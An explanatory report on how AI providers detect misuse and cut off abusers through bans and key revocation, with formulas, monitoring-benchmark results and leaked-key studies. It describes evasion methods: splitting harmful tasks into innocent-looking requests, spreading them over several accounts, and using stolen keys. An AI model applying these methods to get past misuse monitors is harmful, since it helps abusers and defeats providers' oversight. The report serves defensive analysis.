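# Account Bans and Key Revocation as a Control on AI Misuse

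## How a provider cuts off an abusive user

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intruder who stole a customer's key to the Claude models and used that customer's account to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. The intruder broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity platform. Anthropic can disable any such key, but how much misuse does this prevent if abuse can run for weeks beforehand and the abuser can look for another key the next day?

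Most people use the strongest AI models through a provider, a company that hosts a model on its servers and gives others access over the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known providers. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can examine it, refuse it, or shut out whoever sent it. Account bans and key revocation shut out the user, whereas training a model to refuse harmful requests acts on one request at a time. Bans and revocation work only if the model's files stay with the provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement, so nobody can ban its users.

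People disagree about how much bans limit misuse. Some regard hosting as a strong point of control, because an abuser who loses the provider loses the model. This is convincing to the extent that providers notice abuse early. Others think bans mainly make abuse harder, and stop only those who can't or won't spend the money and effort to get a new account or another stolen key. The most sceptical view is that bans make little difference, because a banned abuser can move to another provider or to an open-weight model. This view becomes more convincing as those substitutes approach the quality of the model the abuser lost. Different views may be right for different abusers, since a state espionage service has a much larger budget for getting around a ban than a bored teenager does.

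### What the provider can switch off

Someone who chats with a model in a browser logs in to an account. The browser then stores a session token, which keeps the user logged in without a password, so a thief who copies the token can get in without one too. Software instead uses an API key, a secret string that gives it access to the provider's model. The provider bills that use to the key's owner. Anthropic compares the key to a credit card number in *API Key Best Practices*, its guide for customers.

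Businesses usually hold an organisation account with several members and several keys. OpenAI lets an organisation divide its work into projects, each with its own keys and spending controls, so that staff can revoke one key without stopping everything else. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model sends all its customers' requests under its own key, so the provider cannot tell the customers apart unless the company labels their requests.

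The measures a provider can take vary in severity. The mildest is to block a single request, which leaves the user free to keep the account and try again. A block is not a judgment of the user, and OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they broke a rule. A suspension closes access temporarily. A ban closes the account, or all of an organisation's accounts, for breaking the provider's rules. Revocation disables a key or session token but leaves the account open, so an honest owner can create a new key and continue.

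Which measure fits depends on whose account the abuser is using. A ban penalises the right person if the abuser opened the account, but it punishes the victim if an intruder is using a stolen key. Revoking the key also disrupts the victim's work, because every program that relied on it stops until the owner installs a new one. The provider may struggle to tell the two situations apart because, as Anthropic points out, activity under a stolen key appears to be the legitimate owner's. OpenAI has a separate security restriction for accounts that someone else seems to have entered, and it asks customers who appeal against a closure to give the dates of any suspected unauthorised access.

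Revocation also does not fix the breach that let the thieves in. Anthropic describes one scheme in which malicious software stayed on victims' devices and kept sending the thieves new session tokens after a reset. In such a case, the provider can keep revoking tokens, but the software remains on a device the provider does not control.

### From the first abusive request to the cut-off

The process starts with the first abusive request, when automated classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, scan the traffic and flag what looks dangerous. Some abuse is obvious from a single request, but Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that espionage and data extortion campaigns surface only when its classifiers can look across many requests. A human reviewer may then read the flagged material and confirm or correct the classification, as Google describes for its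 Gemini models in *Abuse monitoring*. Next, a person or a fixed rule determines which measure the provider applies. A determined abuser then tries to come back and may face an identity check.

Four intervals on this line show how well the control works. Detection time runs from the first abusive request to the moment the provider recognises the abuse. Response time runs from that recognition to the moment the account or key no longer works. Together they make up the access time, which is how long an abuser could use one account or key:

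access time = detection time + response time

Re-entry time begins at the cut-off and ends when the abuser has regained access to the same provider.

The moment of recognition is hard to pin down. When software acts on its own flag, recognition happens when the flag is raised. When a reviewer has to confirm the flag, recognition happens at confirmation, so any time the flag spends in a queue counts as detection time. A provider that started the response clock at the flag would report faster detection and a slower response for the same event. The access time would be the same either way, so it is the safer figure to compare.

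How quickly a provider cuts off an abusive user depends partly on its policy. OpenAI classifies requests by how likely they are to elicit hazardous information, currently focusing on biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. (The instructions date from the launch of GPT-5 and still name that model, though their code samples use GPT-6.1 Terra.) The delay is deliberate, probably because many customers can share an organisation's key and an honest company needs time to find the one causing the trouble.

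A company can avoid this by sending safety identifiers. A safety identifier is a stable code that the company attaches to each request to identify the end user, normally scrambled so that it reveals no name. OpenAI recommends these identifiers in *Safety best practices* but does not require them. They let OpenAI block one end user without affecting the others, though OpenAI currently has no way to lift a block on an identifier. The block's effectiveness also depends on the company's sign-up process, because a blocked user who opens a new account would get a new identifier. OpenAI therefore asks its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts with them.

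OpenAI handles suspected hacking differently. Under the rules in *Cybersecurity checks*, it may temporarily withdraw a model from a whole organisation once suspicious traffic passes a threshold. If the organisation sends identifiers for its end users, OpenAI may instead withdraw the model from a single user, after human review and warnings. The suspension lasts seven days, whereas in the biological procedure seven days is the usual notice before the cut-off.

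Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. API customers get these warnings when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds. Grounds for a ban include repeated violations and signing up from an unsupported location. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, and a member whose own account is in good standing may then ask for a review. Users banned by Anthropic can appeal through a form, and OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings, suspensions and closures. For the Gemini API, Google escalates from an email about the customer's use to temporary limits and then to temporary suspension.

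The effect of a warning depends on who receives it. It helps the owner of a stolen key, who learns of the theft, and a company with one bad customer, which can remove that customer. But a deliberate abuser with their own account learns that the provider has noticed, and can use the time before the cut-off to finish the abuse or arrange a replacement account. OpenAI offers a warning and a chance to correct the problem only for some violations.

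### Who can act, and what each can see

The key's owner can act soonest, because they can delete the key from the provider's console at any time and know best what its normal use looks like. But they have to be monitoring the key, and they can't see how the provider's systems classified the requests.

A site where a key leaks can detect the key but not how it is used. GitHub (2024), the largest site for sharing code, scans its public repositories for Anthropic's keys and forwards any it finds to Anthropic, which automatically deactivates them and emails the owner. OpenAI disables a key immediately when it detects one on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. In these cases, the provider can revoke the key before the first abusive request. But a scan of public code cannot find a key that intruders took from a company's private systems, as they did in the three-week case.

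Many businesses buy a model through a cloud company instead of from its developer. The cloud company then holds the customer's account, sends any warnings and can suspend access. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it may email a customer to ask about suspicious use, and may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not reply. How much the developer sees depends on how the customer buys the model. AWS gives its storage rules in *Data retention*, and Google and OpenAI publish theirs for developers.

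| Route to the model | Content in storage for abuse monitoring | Who may read flagged content | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | All, for 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | All of it |
| Claude Fable, through AWS | All, for up to 30 days | AWS staff | No content |
| Claude Fable 5, through Google Cloud | All, for up to 30 days | Google staff | Content, which the customer must agree to share |
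| OpenAI models, from OpenAI on default terms | Monitoring logs, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | The logs |
| OpenAI models, from OpenAI with zero data retention | None, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Nobody at OpenAI, with the same exception | Results of automated checks |
| Most OpenAI models, through AWS | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS lists automated analysis only | No content |

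These arrangements change quickly. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that when the model came out in June 2026, AWS customers had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days. AWS now reviews content itself and shares none of it with model developers. Google and Anthropic describe their arrangement slightly differently. Google tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells them that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. As of March 2025, Microsoft allowed only its own employees to review flagged prompts on its Azure OpenAI service, and did no human review for customers it had approved for modified monitoring.

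Providers tend to see the least of what their large customers do. For most of its own models, Google does not by default log prompts for abuse monitoring if the customer has a negotiated master agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero data retention, which means they store neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction individually, though some serious risks become visible only across several. Anthropic notes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that misuse of an enterprise's stolen credentials is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Zero retention is therefore likely to delay detection most for intruders using stolen keys, who are already the hardest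 to detect.

Anthropic's first remedy was to require at least 30 days' data retention by default for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, which it lists in *Covered Models*. The requirement doesn't cover its other models, so customers with zero retention keep it on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. On AWS, for instance, nobody stores the content of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. Every misuse case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, except for one case of illicit distillation (covertly training another model on Claude's outputs, against Anthropic's terms).

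The newer remedy is to have software look for patterns in stored traffic that the provider's staff cannot read. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, staff see an alert's category and severity, and the customer decides whether to share more. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud storage and searches it for signs of serious misuse, including stolen keys. Flags go directly to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic is required to review them. If a thief uses a large bank's key, the first person to see the alert may therefore be on the bank's own security team, and the speed of the response will depend heavily on that person. Anthropic says it will introduce the scheme in phases, beginning in autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no retention (on AWS, until 31 December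 2026), although Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement still cover their traffic.

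## What a ban is worth in theory and in simulated tests

A cut-off prevents harm only if the lost time makes the abuser fail or give up, and access time and re-entry time don't measure that. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in this paper is for an imaginary provider whose model, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm. The paper offers a method and example numbers, but no measurements of real bans.

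The imaginary provider trains its model to refuse harmful requests, and its classifiers block and log requests that look harmful. It pays people who report jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's refusals, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the incidents are serious enough, a reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Users must also prove their identity, for instance through the US government's login service, so a banned user has trouble opening another account and may draw attention by trying.

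### How much time a ban costs the abuser

To test these safeguards, the provider pays a red team of testers to try to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues advise against banning testers who are caught, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results become more erratic. In their "main evaluation", the provider instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, so they still have a reason to avoid detection.

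In a separate "ban evaluation", a second red team tries to get past the identity checks, and the time this takes sets the penalty for one ban. Testers can't try illegal methods, so experts adjust the figure to allow for them. Clymer and colleagues think a provider needs to do this only once for each set of identity checks, and that existing studies may already provide the figure. That seems optimistic, because the effort of getting a new account can change while the checks stay the same, for example when a new seller of accounts appears.

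Each tester has a safeguard evasion cost curve, which relates the time spent getting round the safeguards to the number of harmful requests the model answered. Suppose a tester gets ten answers in 40 hours, the provider would have banned them twice, and the ban evaluation estimated that each ban adds 15 hours. The curve then places those ten answers at 70 hours. The provider combines the testers' curves and extends them to longer periods.

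Clymer and colleagues explain in an appendix how to test the daily retraining, which they call vulnerability patching. A real abuser can use only a few answers a day, but a tester who finds a jailbreak could rush through the whole set of requests before the next update. The provider therefore patches more often during the test, after 24 hours or a set number of answers (three in their example), whichever comes first. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the provider can make variations of each one and give them to several testers to get more data from each discovery.

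There is no separate appendix on bans, so it is unclear, for example, how to score a tester who starts with ten accounts. Testing bans and patching separately could also miss how they help each other, because an abuser who needs more than a day to get back in may find that the old jailbreak has been patched.

### From lost time to risk

The provider next needs to know how many people would put up with the delay. Clymer and colleagues have experts estimate two things. The time-cost curve gives a person's chance of success after a given amount of time spent on the attempt. The willingness-to-pay distribution describes how long people would keep trying, so the payment is in time rather than money. Together they give an expected amount of harm per year:

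expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts in a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the time-cost curve and *f(t)* is the willingness-to-pay distribution. The integral is the average chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. The provider calculates the expected harm with its model on the market, safeguards included, and again for a world without the model. The difference is the harm that the model adds, and Clymer and colleagues call the whole calculation an uplift model. (Their printed formula for the world without the model contains the curve for an unguarded model, apparently by mistake.)

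Safeguards enter the calculation by stretching the time-cost curve. Suppose an abuser would make *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, so that *r* requests take *r/Q* days. If getting round the safeguards for those requests takes another *E(r)* days, the abuser reaches the same chance of success that much later:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The time lost to bans is part of *E(r)*. Suppose a person needs 90 answers and can get three a day, so they would finish in 30 days without bans. If the provider bans them after every ten answers and each of the eight returns takes two days, they finish on day 46. If people's patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, 37% of them would last 30 days but only 22% would last 46, so the bans cut the number who finish by about two fifths. If each return took ten minutes, the bans would make almost no difference.

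Several of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for bans. It covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. This excludes state espionage services and criminal groups with experience and money. The model counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. It also treats time as the only thing the AI system changes, so if an abuser spends ten minutes buying a replacement account, the model includes the ten minutes but not the price of the account.

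Much of a ban's effect also comes from identity checks. They slow down anyone who has to register again, but they do little against a thief with a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed them.

The provider keeps testing after release, and promises to correct its safeguards or restrict access within one month of learning that the risk is heading over the limit. This deadline is for repairing the whole system and is separate from the response time for a single abuser. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which a jailbreak that works on any request suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need a long time to complete an attempt, so a month is fast enough. They acknowledge that it would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause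 large-scale harm within days.

They also describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Its main use for judging bans may be in showing what to measure, which is how long a banned abuser takes to regain access.

### Three rough formulas

A cruder estimate uses only the access time *L*, the re-entry time *R* and the replacement cost, which is the money and effort needed to get another working account or key. The formulas below are illustrations with made-up inputs and do not come from Clymer and colleagues.

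share of time with access = L / (L + R)

chance of finishing a job of length T before the cut-off = e^(−T/L)

cost per day of access = replacement cost / L

| Access time | Share of time with access, if re-entry takes 1 day | Chance of finishing a 3-hour job | Cost per day of access, at $40 an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 91% | 99% | $4 |
| 5 days | 83% | 98% | $8 |
| 1 day | 50% | 88% | $40 |
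| 1 hour | 4% | 5% | $960 |

Halving an abuser's access time from ten days to five achieves very little by any of these measures. The abuser still has access 83% of the time, almost always finishes the job and pays $8 a day. The large gains come when the access time drops well below both the re-entry time and the length of the job. The first formula depends only on the ratio of *L* to *R*, so doubling the re-entry time has the same effect as halving the access time.

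That formula breaks down if the abuser already holds spare accounts, because re-entry then takes only as long as logging in to the next one. If logging in takes a minute, an abuser whose accounts last an hour each has access 98% of the time, compared with 4% for one who needs a day to return. Even if every replacement takes a day, an abuser with 25 of these accounts would never be without one. Fast bans help against a stockpile only if the provider closes linked accounts together, or if the stock runs out before the abuser can refill it.

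The formula also leaves out people who give up after the first ban, which makes bans look weaker than they are. It treats every round alike, although the provider may recognise a returning abuser sooner and the abuser may have learned to be more careful.

The second formula assumes that the cut-off is equally likely at every moment and that access lasts for *L* on average. Real cut-offs are less random. Where a reviewer has to confirm each flag, hardly anyone loses access in the first few minutes, so short jobs succeed more often than the formula predicts. A fixed notice period, such as OpenAI's usual seven days for hazardous biology requests, works more like a deadline. Someone who needs three more days of access can count on having them, but the formula with a mean of seven days gives a 65% chance. An obviously dangerous job may trigger the classifiers at once, in which case the formula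 overstates the abuser's chance of success.

The formula also assumes that a cut-off ruins the job, but the abuser can often save the work and continue from another account. If access lasts one hour on average, a three-hour job would be cut off three times on average. If each return took a day, the job would take about 75 hours. Being able to save the work therefore replaces a 95% chance of failure with a delay of about three days, and an abuser with spare accounts would face almost no delay.

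The cost formula applies to continuous access with one account at a time. An abuser who waits a day between accounts that each last an hour spends about $38 a day instead of $960, but gets only about an hour of use a day. The formula fails when abusers pay nothing for replacements, for instance because they steal keys themselves, or when they bought the accounts long ago. Prices may also change, since much faster bans would increase demand for replacements, and sellers might charge more or find cheaper ways to supply them.

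Whether the cost deters anyone depends on what the access is worth to them. The $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice would last a month at $960 a day and 20 years at $4 a day. Even bans within an hour would leave the best-funded novice enough money for a two-week attempt, but they would probably deter a spammer who earns $100 a day.

### Harm that a cut-off can interrupt

All three formulas measure access, which is a reasonable proxy for harm when the abuse needs the model throughout, as in fraud run through a chatbot or an intrusion in which the model operates the tools itself. Illicit distillation needs many outputs, so an early ban leaves the copier with less to train on. Other abuse needs the model only until the answer arrives. If a model explains a dangerous procedure or writes a working malicious program, the abuser keeps the text, and a ban can only prevent later requests.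 In such cases, blocking the request matters much more than closing the account afterwards. Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm.

Some jobs fall between these extremes, because the harm builds up over many steps and becomes irreversible at a particular one. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors flag such jobs at the right point in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, and a monitor is a second system that reads what the agent and its user are doing and flags misuse. For each harmful transcript, they marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one simulated case, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the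 stolen data at message 68. A conventional score would count a first flag at message 71 as a success, even though the data has already been sent.

One study tested 17 versions of monitors on a benchmark of about 6,200 simulated transcripts, in some of which the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished these transcripts from harmless ones well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But every monitor did poorly at raising its first flag within the target window, which had a median length of ten messages.

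Some of those misses could be flags that came too early. An early flag might still prevent the harm, but it would stop someone who had not yet done anything wrong. The result therefore doesn't measure how often harm gets through. Still, it means that a high detection rate is weak evidence that bans interrupt harm, unless the provider also knows when the flags came.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

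Early detection is hardest when a harmful project consists largely of questions that an honest student or engineer could ask. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a test for this situation in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), which first appeared in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. In it, a hypothetical abuser has a weak open-weight model that will answer anything and access to a strong hosted model that refuses harmful questions. The weak model splits the task into harmless-looking questions for the strong one, then combines the answers.

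This required questions that were too hard for the weak model, harmful enough for a strong model to refuse, and answerable by a strong model that didn't refuse. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions about hazardous biology, then kept those that several strong models answered the same way, safety-trained Claude models refused, and weak models got wrong in at least four out of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions. A second set of 15 questions covered cybersecurity.

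When the researchers asked the biology questions directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 3% right and GPT-5 got 1.3%, mainly because they refused. When the weak model split the questions up, the scores rose to 46% and 51%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the gain in knowledge is smaller than the rise in scores. The gain also depended on which model split the questions. When Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, did so, GPT-5's help added nothing because Qwen already scored 73% alone. A ban from GPT-5 would not have lowered that abuser's score on these questions.

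The researchers then tested whether Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safety classifier, could detect the split-up questions. They compared these with split-up questions on similar subjects that the hosted models don't refuse, which is a harder test than picking out hazardous biology from everyday traffic. Classifying one request at a time, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on the split-up questions and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89, but the split-up questions remained much harder to detect.

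The next test let the detector consider a user's history, and assumed that the provider could trace all the requests to one account. A user can easily evade a detector that reads only the latest requests by sending many harmless ones, so this detector kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history. A model then read these together and judged the user. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Looking across requests therefore helps, and it helps more when the judge is a more capable model. Both models are now old, so a current provider could presumably do better.

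An AUC of 0.86 is still a poor basis for automatic bans. With thresholds set to catch 90% of harmful cases, and one request in 100 harmful, only 1.5% of flags on single requests and 13% of flags based on a user's history were correct. (The researchers call the share of wrong flags a false-positive rate, a term that usually means the share of harmless cases flagged.) A provider that banned on those flags would mostly ban innocent people. It would need human reviewers or further evidence, and either would add to the access time.

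Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, got better results by using the history differently. Experts first list the components that a particular attack requires. The system then checks the model's outputs in each session against the list, ignoring what users say they want, and keeps a running inventory of the components each user has received. It flags a user who has collected enough components of any one attack. Harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, so they can't push earlier evidence out of it.

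In a test with 336 simulated scenarios, Magnet caught 75% of the attacks, while a detector that judged each session alone caught 44.6%. About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, compared with 96% of the simpler detector's. However, the attacks came from only two areas, and Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. The test set also had roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. In real traffic, where abusers are rare, a much larger share of the flags would be wrong.

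### Abuse spread over several accounts

Monitoring a user's history is harder when one person has several accounts, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that changing accounts takes effort, because the abuser has to set up each one and find ways to pay and pass verification. Identity rules in banking may limit how many accounts one person can use, and moving between accounts may create patterns that the provider can notice. The researchers also note that Anthropic found and banned the accounts behind an espionage campaign whose operators had split the work into plausible requests, although they concede that Anthropic did not say how the work was distributed over the accounts. They suggest that providers make throwaway identities harder to get.

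This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the cost of a new account, which they don't measure. If that cost is very low, a history that restarts with each account will often be too short to show anything. Isak and Dressman leave the problem to future work and assume that the abuser keeps one user ID.

A later paper with the same lead author, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), deals with it directly. Brown and colleagues built a simulated attacker that spread hacking exercises over separate accounts. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught almost all attacks that stayed within a conversation, but only 20% of the distributed ones. Their own monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group accumulates enough mildly suspicious material, a language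 model reads the most suspicious parts together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Because this step is rare, about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

| Simulated traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
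| 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The new monitor also detected campaigns sooner. In the larger traffic sample, its slowest detections (the 99th percentile) came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor. This was at a more sensitive setting, which caught 85% of campaigns and stopped 4.3% of harmless conversations. The formulas above suggest that cutting detection time by about a third changes little when the abuser can return quickly.

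The false alarm rate is the larger obstacle. At 1.5%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly stop about 15,000 of them. The monitor in the test only refused requests. A provider that used it to ban people would also have to decide which accounts in a suspicious group belonged to the attacker and which to someone with a similar but honest project. Brown and Bhargav's team found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real services have a far smaller proportion of attackers than either sample.

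They also had six people attack the system for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The team used the weaknesses this exposed to improve the design, but a determined attacker could still hide some of the evidence. Unexpectedly, people trying out jailbreaks tended to reuse variations of the same ones after switching user IDs, which let the monitor connect their attempts. An abuser who opens a new account can therefore still be linked to their earlier activity if their habits are recognisable.

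*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an attacker can retry under new identities that look just like those of honest newcomers, no monitor that relies on the requests and account data can both reliably stop tasks split into smaller requests and keep wrongful blocks low. This is because the provider may understand exactly what each request is for and still not know whether one person is collecting all the answers.

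In the experiments, a monitor could block at most 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help the attacker sought and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten monitoring policies tested either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. The tests used synthetic programming tasks, with honest requests constructed to match the attacker's, so they show what can happen in a hard case but not how often it happens.

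The two results are compatible because the studies assume different attackers. The monitor in the first study works when an attacker's requests resemble one another more than they resemble other users' requests, and Sun and colleagues deliberately remove that resemblance. Real abusers probably range from careless ones who leave plenty of traces to a few who leave almost none. Sun and colleagues conclude that to stop the careful ones, a provider needs either reliable ways to link identities or a way to make new identities and repeated attempts expensive. Making accounts expensive to replace would help in two ways. Each ban would cost the abuser more, and more of the abuser's requests would stay together in one history, where a monitor is more likely to notice them.

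## Leaked keys: how soon they are used and how long they keep working

A stolen key lets an abuser avoid opening a new account. Thieves often don't need to break in to get one, since owners leak many keys themselves, for example by leaving them in code they publish. How much use a thief gets from a leaked key depends on how soon after the leak it is first used and how soon after the leak it is revoked. Outsiders can measure both times without a provider's help, by planting keys of their own or by checking whether keys they find still work.

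### How soon someone tries a leaked key

Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment by Entro, which sells key protection. Entro's researchers created working keys for AWS, whose customers can use AI models from Anthropic and other developers, and left them in public GitHub code, on the text-sharing site Pastebin and on Reddit. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest. Some of the people or programs that found the keys checked how much the account was spending and which AI models it could reach. They then tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt failed because Entro had not given the keys permission to do so.

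This is the most relevant of the planted-key experiments because it recorded attempts to run models, but Cabra doesn't give the number of keys, and a few unusual ones could shift the average a lot. The 17 minutes also cover only the time until the first probe of the account, and a thief would need somewhat longer to get any output from a model.

*Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), by Codatus, another small security company, describes its sample more clearly. Codatus put one AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made each repository public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The earliest contact came after six minutes, so an owner who noticed the mistake at once could have acted before then.

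How soon a leaked key is used also depends on where it leaks. *Gone in 60 seconds*, an article by the security company ThreatDown, describes an experiment in which researchers left tripwire credentials in many kinds of public places. These credentials do nothing except alert their owner when someone tries them. The fastest attempt came in less than a minute, on a registry where JavaScript programmers share packages. Because that is the best time from one location, it is a poor guide to how soon a typical leaked key is used.

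The first person to try a leaked key may not be a thief. A guest author at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, posted AWS keys on GitHub and received the first alerts that someone was trying them within minutes. Almost all the attempts came from a single company. Security companies and researchers also test leaked keys, so experiments that count every attempt probably make thieves look faster than they are. Keys the same author planted elsewhere went untested for days.

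The closest academic study, *How bad can it git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), found that someone searching GitHub could discover a newly published secret after a median of 20 seconds. It did not test how soon thieves would use a planted key. Still, such fast discovery makes the security companies' figures of several minutes plausible, even though these companies profit from alarm about leaks.

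Where these experiments state the type of key planted, the keys all belonged to AWS accounts. For keys to AI services, the best evidence comes from Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It handled cases in which, within minutes, thieves took keys that their owners had accidentally exposed and used them in a service that resells access to AI models. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims discovered and stopped the use, but Unit 42 doesn't make clear whether this figure covers one case or several. Companies call in an incident-response team when the damage is serious, so these cases are probably much worse than average.

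Smaller customers have also reported heavy losses. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* repeats a Reddit user's account of $82,314 in charges made with a stolen Google key over two days in February 2026. The user normally spent about $180 a month, so the charges equaled about 38 years of normal spending. Revoking the key after two days would have been faster than most owners manage, but too late to prevent this loss.

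### How long leaked keys keep working

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites, using a September 2025 archive of everything a browser loads from each page, including scripts from other companies. It found about two million strings that looked like keys to 14 services, among them AWS, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. The researchers tested these with harmless requests to the services, and 1,748 keys worked. Of these, 181 were OpenAI keys, which appeared on 256 sites. The true number of exposed keys must be higher, because the software recognised 557 types of credential and the researchers tested only those belonging to the 14 services.

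A search of older snapshots going back five years found that the keys had been public for an average of 12 months and a maximum of 60. The average is not typical of leaked keys in general, because the sample contains only keys that still worked in September 2025. A key that its owner revoked within an hour would almost never appear in it. But the keys in the sample were still public when the count ended, so their full lifetimes will be longer than these figures.

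The search also found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key, of which 18% worked. Demir and colleagues think most of the others were real keys that someone had already revoked or replaced. If so, most OpenAI keys on public web pages no longer work, and a minority remain usable for a long time. The study doesn't show whether the owners or OpenAI disabled the keys that stopped working.

The researchers then emailed the owners of the affected sites. More than half of the 9,746 emails bounced, but at least one message reached 71% of the sites. They checked every day for two weeks, and once more after almost six months, whether the keys were still on the pages and still worked.

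| | Before the emails | Day 14 | Day 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures still on the web | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys still working | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

In the first 14 days, exposures fell by 50% but the number of working keys fell by only 26%. On day 172, 56% of the keys still worked. Exposures had risen again by then, probably because some owners put the keys back by accident. (The two rows start from different totals, probably because a few services blocked the researchers' checks.) The study had no comparison group of owners who received no email, but without any intervention only about 10% of keys had disappeared in the first month of exposure, so the emails very likely made a difference.

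Exposures fell most steeply for OpenAI keys, from 153 to 44. But OpenAI was among the services where an especially large share of sites removed the key without revoking it. AWS customers did better, revoking 55% of their keys within two weeks.

### Why removing a key does not disable it

A leaked key works until someone revokes it in the provider's records, because the provider's servers check the key in each request against those records. Deleting the key from the web page where it appeared stops new visitors from finding it there, but copies may remain in web archives or in a thief's collection. In the experiment by Codatus, someone who had collected keys kept testing them for a day after the repositories became private again.

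Demir and colleagues suggest several reasons why owners remove a leaked key without revoking it. Some may think removal is enough, or that the key is harmless or no longer in use. Others may use the same key in several places, so revoking it would break other things. Of the 53 owners who acknowledged the warning, 39 had not known about the leak. Most of the rest had known and left the key where it was.

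*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes a leaked key that still worked about five months later. LiteLLM, an open-source tool popular with AI developers, accidentally published a file containing a master key in May 2026. The company took the file down but didn't revoke the key. In October an attacker used it to take control of LiteLLM's code and release a version that stole users' credentials. People downloaded that version about 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

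LiteLLM's key therefore kept working for five months after its owner learned of the leak. The case also shows that a leaked key isn't safe just because nobody uses it in the first few days, although the experiments with planted keys could easily suggest that it is.

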